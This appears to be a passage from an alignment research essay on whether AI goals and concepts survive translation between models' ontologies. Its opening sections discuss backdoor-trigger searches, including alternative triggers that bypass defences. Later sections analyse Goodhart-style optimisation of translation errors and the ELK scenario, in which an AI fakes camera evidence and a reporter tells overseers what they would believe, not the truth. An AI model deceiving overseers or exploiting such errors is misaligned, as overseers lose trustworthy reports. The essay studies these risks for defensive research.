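The higher a search's recovery rate, the more a null result should lower the estimated chance of a disagreement. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B contains a disagreement of a certain kind. If its search recovers 90 percent of planted disagreements of that kind and then finds nothing in B, the chance falls to 9 percent. If the search recovers only 20 percent, the chance falls to 44 percent. The recovery rate is also uncertain. Even if a search finds all 20 planted disagreements in a test, the 95 percent lower limit on its recovery rate is 86 percent.

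A search may activate a planted backdoor with an input other than the planted trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found such alternative triggers in backdoored image classifiers. Some still worked more than 90 percent of the time after defences had made the original trigger useless. An alternative trigger should count as a recovery if it moves the network's representation in the same direction as the planted trigger does. The search should also be run on the network before the backdoor is planted, since some of the inputs it finds may be ordinary adversarial examples.

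A company might then report that it found no disagreement in three million requests from last month's traffic, or in 10,000 searches that each ran for 500 steps and could add at most 20 English words. It could also report that the same searches recovered 18 of 20 planted one-phrase triggers, 5 of 20 three-phrase triggers and no signature backdoors. A reader could conclude that a one-phrase English trigger is unlikely, but that the company has learned little about more complicated triggers or other languages.

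## Does a goal survive translation outside the data that fitted the map?

A monitor only sorts the inputs it receives, but an agent pursuing a goal also changes which situations come up, so a translated goal has to hold in more of them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of states in which it models the world. Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no atoms as separate objects, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until someone restates the goal in the new model's terms.

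Defining the goal through sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because an agent's builders usually care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Four squares become five

Let U be a utility function, which gives each state of the old ontology a number. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. This may seem backwards, but U only accepts old states, so a new state has to become an old one before U can score it. The translated utility is U∘φ:

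(U∘φ)(j) = Σ_i φ_ij U(i)

Here φ_ij is the probability that new state j counts as old state i. A probe transfers between networks by the same rule, with its readout w becoming M′ᵀw just as the list of utilities U becomes φᵀU.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a reverse map φ′ from old states to new ones, and requires each model to simulate the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action x in the old and new models, and let S₀ and S₁ hold the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the same result as acting in the new model. The search therefore minimises

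Σ_x [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ′T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ′)] + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ′)

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns, one column per state.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was:

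| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, represented by the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). The translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should stand at the new right end, as most people would expect.

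The goal "stand on the second square" translates less well. Its utilities, (0, 1, 0, 0), become (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle square gets about half the value of the second. This value doesn't reflect ordinary uncertainty, because no observation could reveal that the middle square was the old second square. The agent will still act on it. If moving from the middle to the second square lowers utility by 0.6 and staying has no penalty, the agent will stay, because staying yields about 0.5 and moving yields 0.4.

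The end squares translate cleanly because the agent can see them. The inner squares all look alike and differ only in their distances from the ends, and those distances changed. De Blanc notes that φ and φ′ nearly undo each other, but applying both returns the middle square to itself only 28 percent of the time. Even a good round trip wouldn't prove that the map is right.

### Every state counts equally

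Moving left from the new third square should always lead to the second. Translating into the old model and back gives this result a probability of 0.355, which adds ln(1/0.355), or 1.04, to the total that de Blanc minimises. It would add the same amount even if the agent visited the third square only once in a million steps.

A map fitted on anchors weights inputs by how often they occur, so the same error on a one-in-a-million input would barely affect the fit. De Blanc's criterion weights all states equally, which protects rare states in a way that least squares doesn't. But it needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for a neural network, and de Blanc says the method isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. Equal weighting also depends on how someone divided the world into states, because splitting one state into two identical copies doubles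 its weight.

Another weakness of the method for goals is that it matches every new state to at least one old state, even if the new state resembles none of the old ones, because every column of φ has to add up to 1. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a goal that is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. An agent with a learned model has to find both John Smith and his health among the model's variables, and the description may match none of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats ontological crises as part of the wider difficulty that models of the world at different levels of detail don't correspond perfectly and may contradict one another.

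### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a latent variable, which the agent infers instead of observing. Call these Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem has three conditions:

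1. Agreement on observables: both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint probabilities.
2. Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
3. Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone.

Alice's latent is then a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the first two conditions. A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Temperature is an example. Alice can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two distant portions, and once she knows it, the molecules in one portion give her no further information about those in the other. Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature but has a latent that accounts for all the information the two portions share. The temperature is part of that information because either portion is enough to work it out, so Bob's latent must determine it.

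Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants the guarantee to cover every possible Bob. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because the two observations are independent given either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation separately, which is what redundancy means.

"Harmful request" doesn't obviously qualify. If a long document contains one injected instruction, only one half reveals it, so the two halves are not redundant and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Another pair of observations might work, but someone has to find it. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists, and that function may be far from linear. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

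### The guarantee is an average

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy H, in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition to within δ bits, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ δ + 2ε

All of these quantities are averages over the distribution that Alice and Bob share. In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12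 bits.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. They make up only 6 percent of cases, but for them the median is close to a fair coin flip, with about 1 bit of uncertainty. If Carol later received only nearly fair coins, her average uncertainty would rise from 0.058 bits to almost 1 bit, even though her model had not changed.

The bound constrains rare cases even less. An average of 0.12 bits allows a full bit of uncertainty in up to 12 percent of cases, and a complete failure on one input in a million adds only a millionth of a bit to the average. The approximate theorem still requires exact agreement on the observables, which is as hard to achieve as the identical outputs in the basic identifiability theorem.

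### Pursuing a goal changes the inputs

Like the planner in a stitched world model, an agent with a goal takes the action with the highest score. It therefore favours both good actions and ones that the translation overrates, so it is in effect searching for errors in the translation. The highest-scoring actions are also likely to be unusual, so they lead to situations that the anchors didn't cover.

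A simple model shows how much this matters. Let V be an action's true value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the translated value be V + X, where X is an independent error with standard deviation σ. If both are normal, an action with translated value s has an average true value of

E[V | V + X = s] = s/(1 + σ²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of a high score that is real | True value of the best of 1,000 actions | True value of the best of 1 million |
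|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

An error that grows from 0.1 to 1 when the agent leaves the fitting distribution would be realistic, since the typical error on the rare feature in the earlier ridge example grew from 0.08 to 0.8 when the inputs shifted. With an error of 1, the agent would get only half the value its scores predict. But if the errors are normal and constant in size, more search still helps, because the true value of the top-scoring action keeps rising with the number of candidates.

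### Errors with heavy tails

This changes if extreme errors are more common than extreme values. Suppose the error is usually zero but equals 10 for one action in 100,000. Among ten million actions, about 13,500 have a true value above 3, and 100 have the large error. An agent that picks at random among actions scoring above 3 gets an average true value of 3.3. If it raises the threshold to 5, only three actions have a true value high enough to qualify, but the 100 actions with the large error still qualify, so the average true value falls to 0.14.

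In this example, a threshold above 10 would make true value matter again, because no error is larger than 10. A heavy-tailed error has no such limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of actions scoring above t returns to the average of all actions as t increases, so the agent ends up no better off than if it had picked at random. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

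Keeping the agent close to its usual behaviour, typically by penalising the KL divergence from a reference policy, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a score of size t has a probability of about t⁻³ under that policy. Giving a score of 1,000 a probability of 0.001 raises the average score by 1 and adds only 0.013 units of divergence. Giving a score of a million a probability of one in a million raises the average by the same amount and adds only about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues show that with any heavy-tailed score, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average with almost no divergence. Training doesn't necessarily find such a policy, and they think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow.

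Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. On 16,000 replies from a chat model, one reward model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but still consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, and it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward models' errors are light-tailed too. They add that the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

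Optimisation can do more harm when the goal and the error are not independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but constructs a heavy-tailed case in which too much optimisation does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a more extreme case, where the length of the error's tail depends on the true value. Stronger selection then drives the expected true value down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every true value.

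A simplified version needs only normally distributed errors. Suppose ordinary plans have a true value of 0 and a translation error with standard deviation 0.1, while one plan in a million is dangerous, with a true value of −10 and an error with standard deviation 5. A dangerous plan has a 1.4 percent chance of scoring above 1, while an ordinary plan would need an error of ten standard deviations. Almost every plan that scores above 1 is therefore dangerous. Large errors and dangerous plans could plausibly coincide for a fitted map, because its errors tend to be largest in unfamiliar situations, where people are also least likely to have prevented disasters.

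### The case that concepts translate

The best reason for optimism is that different minds already seem to share many concepts. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be far too few if they had to search through every possible meaning. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that learners must rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. They also suggest that AI systems might settle on the same concepts because representing a natural latent, the smallest variable that explains how parts of the world are related, helps a system with limited capacity predict well.

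Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) argues that if such natural abstractions exist for most human concepts, people can translate those concepts faithfully and robustly into the ontology of a powerful AI, and the translations won't be extremely long. Otherwise, an AI that cares about keeping humans around would apply its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fits that concept but needs fewer resources. Wentworth attributes this second view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Wentworth gives it about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being true, and considers a 99 percent probability of doom reasonable if it is.

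Yudkowsky replies that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects growing differences in concepts about actions. He expects the largest differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand", and he places human values in this group. Another participant objects that a system which predicts people well needs variables for what they value, so it should contain these concepts anyway.

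Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can reliably train an AI to pursue a chosen concept, even if the AI has that concept. Wentworth agrees that ordinary machine-learning methods won't do this. A translation can therefore be correct without giving the AI the goal it describes.

### The case that concepts come apart

A faithful translation doesn't help if the original concept doesn't cover the new situation. Suppose that among the requests people used to define "harmful", the ones that could injure someone were exactly the ones that were illegal. At least three rules then fit every example. The first scores a request 1 if it could injure someone and 0 otherwise, the second scores it 1 if it is illegal and 0 otherwise, and the third averages those two scores. Under these rules, a legal but dangerous request scores 1, 0 and 0.5. The people who chose the examples may never have decided which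 rule they meant.

This breakdown is called model splintering. It happens when a more detailed model divides a state that the old model treated as one. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure as the same state, while a more accurate law also has to distinguish the sizes of their molecules. If q is the function that removes the new details, a goal R* in the new model is consistent with the old goal R when

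R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. Usually many different goals pass this test, and their disagreements appear only in situations where features that used to go together have separated.

The history of moral language supports this view. "Honour" once covered personal integrity, reputation, rank and chastity, and no study of how people used the word in one century would settle what it should require in another. Better anchors can't solve this problem, because the missing information isn't in either model. An agent can instead work out several natural extensions of its goal, notice when they disagree, and then act cautiously or ask people. De Blanc's φ, by contrast, would give the middle square half the value without warning that a choice had been made.

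Adding detail doesn't always split a goal. If every new feature still occurs together with the old ones, all the natural extensions of the goal agree. How often a goal splits therefore depends on how far an agent's actions take it from familiar situations.

### The case that a translator fits only where people can check

Even if the AI has the concept and there is a clear answer, training may select the wrong translation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people choose plans whose predicted videos look good. A plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera would also look good. The AI's internal model must represent this trick to predict the video, so the aim is to train a "reporter" that reads the internal model and answers questions such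 as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters fit those answers:

- The direct translator finds the facts about the diamond in the AI's model and expresses them in human concepts.
- The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the planned actions from the AI's model, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

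Both reporters have the same loss on the training data, but only the direct translator reports a theft that the camera doesn't show. If people mislabel 1 percent of the training cases, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the direct translator is marked wrong for them.

For a large enough AI, a human simulator could be simpler than a direct translator, so training that prefers simplicity may not produce the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed. A direct translator needs only the links between concepts, which can become more complicated as the AI's model grows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that searching for just any mapping from the AI's model to the human one may therefore find the human simulator.

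Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter can use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds consistent with the video, then describe that world. Its answers then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

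These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing they considered rules out training finding the human simulator, not that it usually would. They see some hope in penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the AI has already done. They are also less worried about neat mismatches, such as between atoms and quantum fields, than about messy ones that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions.

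### Conditions for an exact linear translation

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when human feedback determines a goal that an AI states in its own features. They describe a full course of behaviour ξ by a list λ(ξ), which gives the strength of each feature the person cares about. The value of the behaviour is the weighted sum Rᵀλ(ξ). A second list, λ̂(ξ), describes the same behaviour in the AI's features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ with

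Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ

The person sees only an observation o, not ξ itself, and gives feedback based on ε(o), the features they believe are present. The translation is belief-compatible if the same matrix also turns ε̂(o), the AI's model of those beliefs, into ε(o) for every observation.

If such a matrix exists, the AI's features can express the person's goal, with weights ΨᵀR. The AI's model is complete if any two sets of weights that predict the same feedback also assign the same value to every course of behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that when both conditions hold, any weights that reproduce the person's feedback give the right value to every course of behaviour, so nobody has to know Ψ.

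Completeness can fail, as it does in one of the paper's examples, where a person judges four blocks of code by four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is therefore zero in all four blocks, so the feedback is the same whether the person hates vulnerabilities or loves them, and a system that infers the goal from it could reward them. An anchor set that doesn't vary along some direction has the same problem.

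Adding one block with a vulnerability that the person notices solves the problem. If that block gets −4 and a block that seems to differ only in having no vulnerability gets 1, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −5. The person still overlooks the other vulnerability, but this does no harm as long as the model correctly records what the person believed.

The hard part is making the translation hold for every possible ξ. If Ψ is only approximately right, the error in the value of ξ is Rᵀ(Ψλ̂(ξ) − λ(ξ)). This is the error X from the selection model, and an agent that maximises the translated value will favour behaviour for which this error is large. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models as the features, since sparse autoencoders already map such representations linearly to features that people can interpret. But researchers fit those maps on samples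 of text, so this supports a translation that is good on average, not one that holds for every course of behaviour.

### What the network experiments test

The experiments in earlier sections bear most directly on the claim that different systems share concepts. Alpman and Altun carried harmfulness probes between models with maps fitted on encyclopedia text, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* did the same with steering directions for words left out of the fit. One would expect both results if natural abstractions exist. But these models learned from text and images that people made or chose, so the results are weaker evidence about a system that learned from very different data. Sadeghi and Becker caution that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the receiving model, not that the two representations are identical.

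*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) fitted a least-squares map between the input embeddings of two language models, then used such a map to pass the output of a speech adapter trained with one model to another model that had never processed audio. It concludes that linear maps connect frozen models only within their training subspaces. A goal that has to apply in new situations needs a map that also works outside those subspaces.

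| Claim | Do the network experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| Two systems share a concept that one linear map can carry | Yes, for particular concepts and inputs, with mixed results |
| Concepts that depend on the mind using them differ most | Slightly, through probes for sycophancy and for questions a model can't answer |
| The original concept has an answer in the new situation | No, because the tests use cases that someone could label |
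| Training finds a translation that is right where people can't check | No, for the same reason |
| The translation holds for every course of behaviour | No sample can confirm this, but one disagreement input can refute it |
| A translated goal stays good when an agent maximises it | No |

The evidence on Yudkowsky's prediction is mixed. The prompts that made models sycophantic often differed from one model to another, but probes for unanswerable questions transferred well. Sycophancy and unanswerability are both much simpler concepts than human values.

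The nearest evidence for the last claim comes from the stitched world models of Li, Ma and colleagues, but they tested planning only in the environments where they had trained the stitches. A more direct test would be to have a model write many replies to each request, select the reply that a translated probe rates least harmful, and ask people to judge how harmful it is. If the selected replies get safer as the number of replies per request grows from ten to ten thousand, the probe's errors are probably light-tailed over that range. If they get safer at first and then more harmful, the translation has failed as a goal, even if its AUROC on ordinary requests is excellent.
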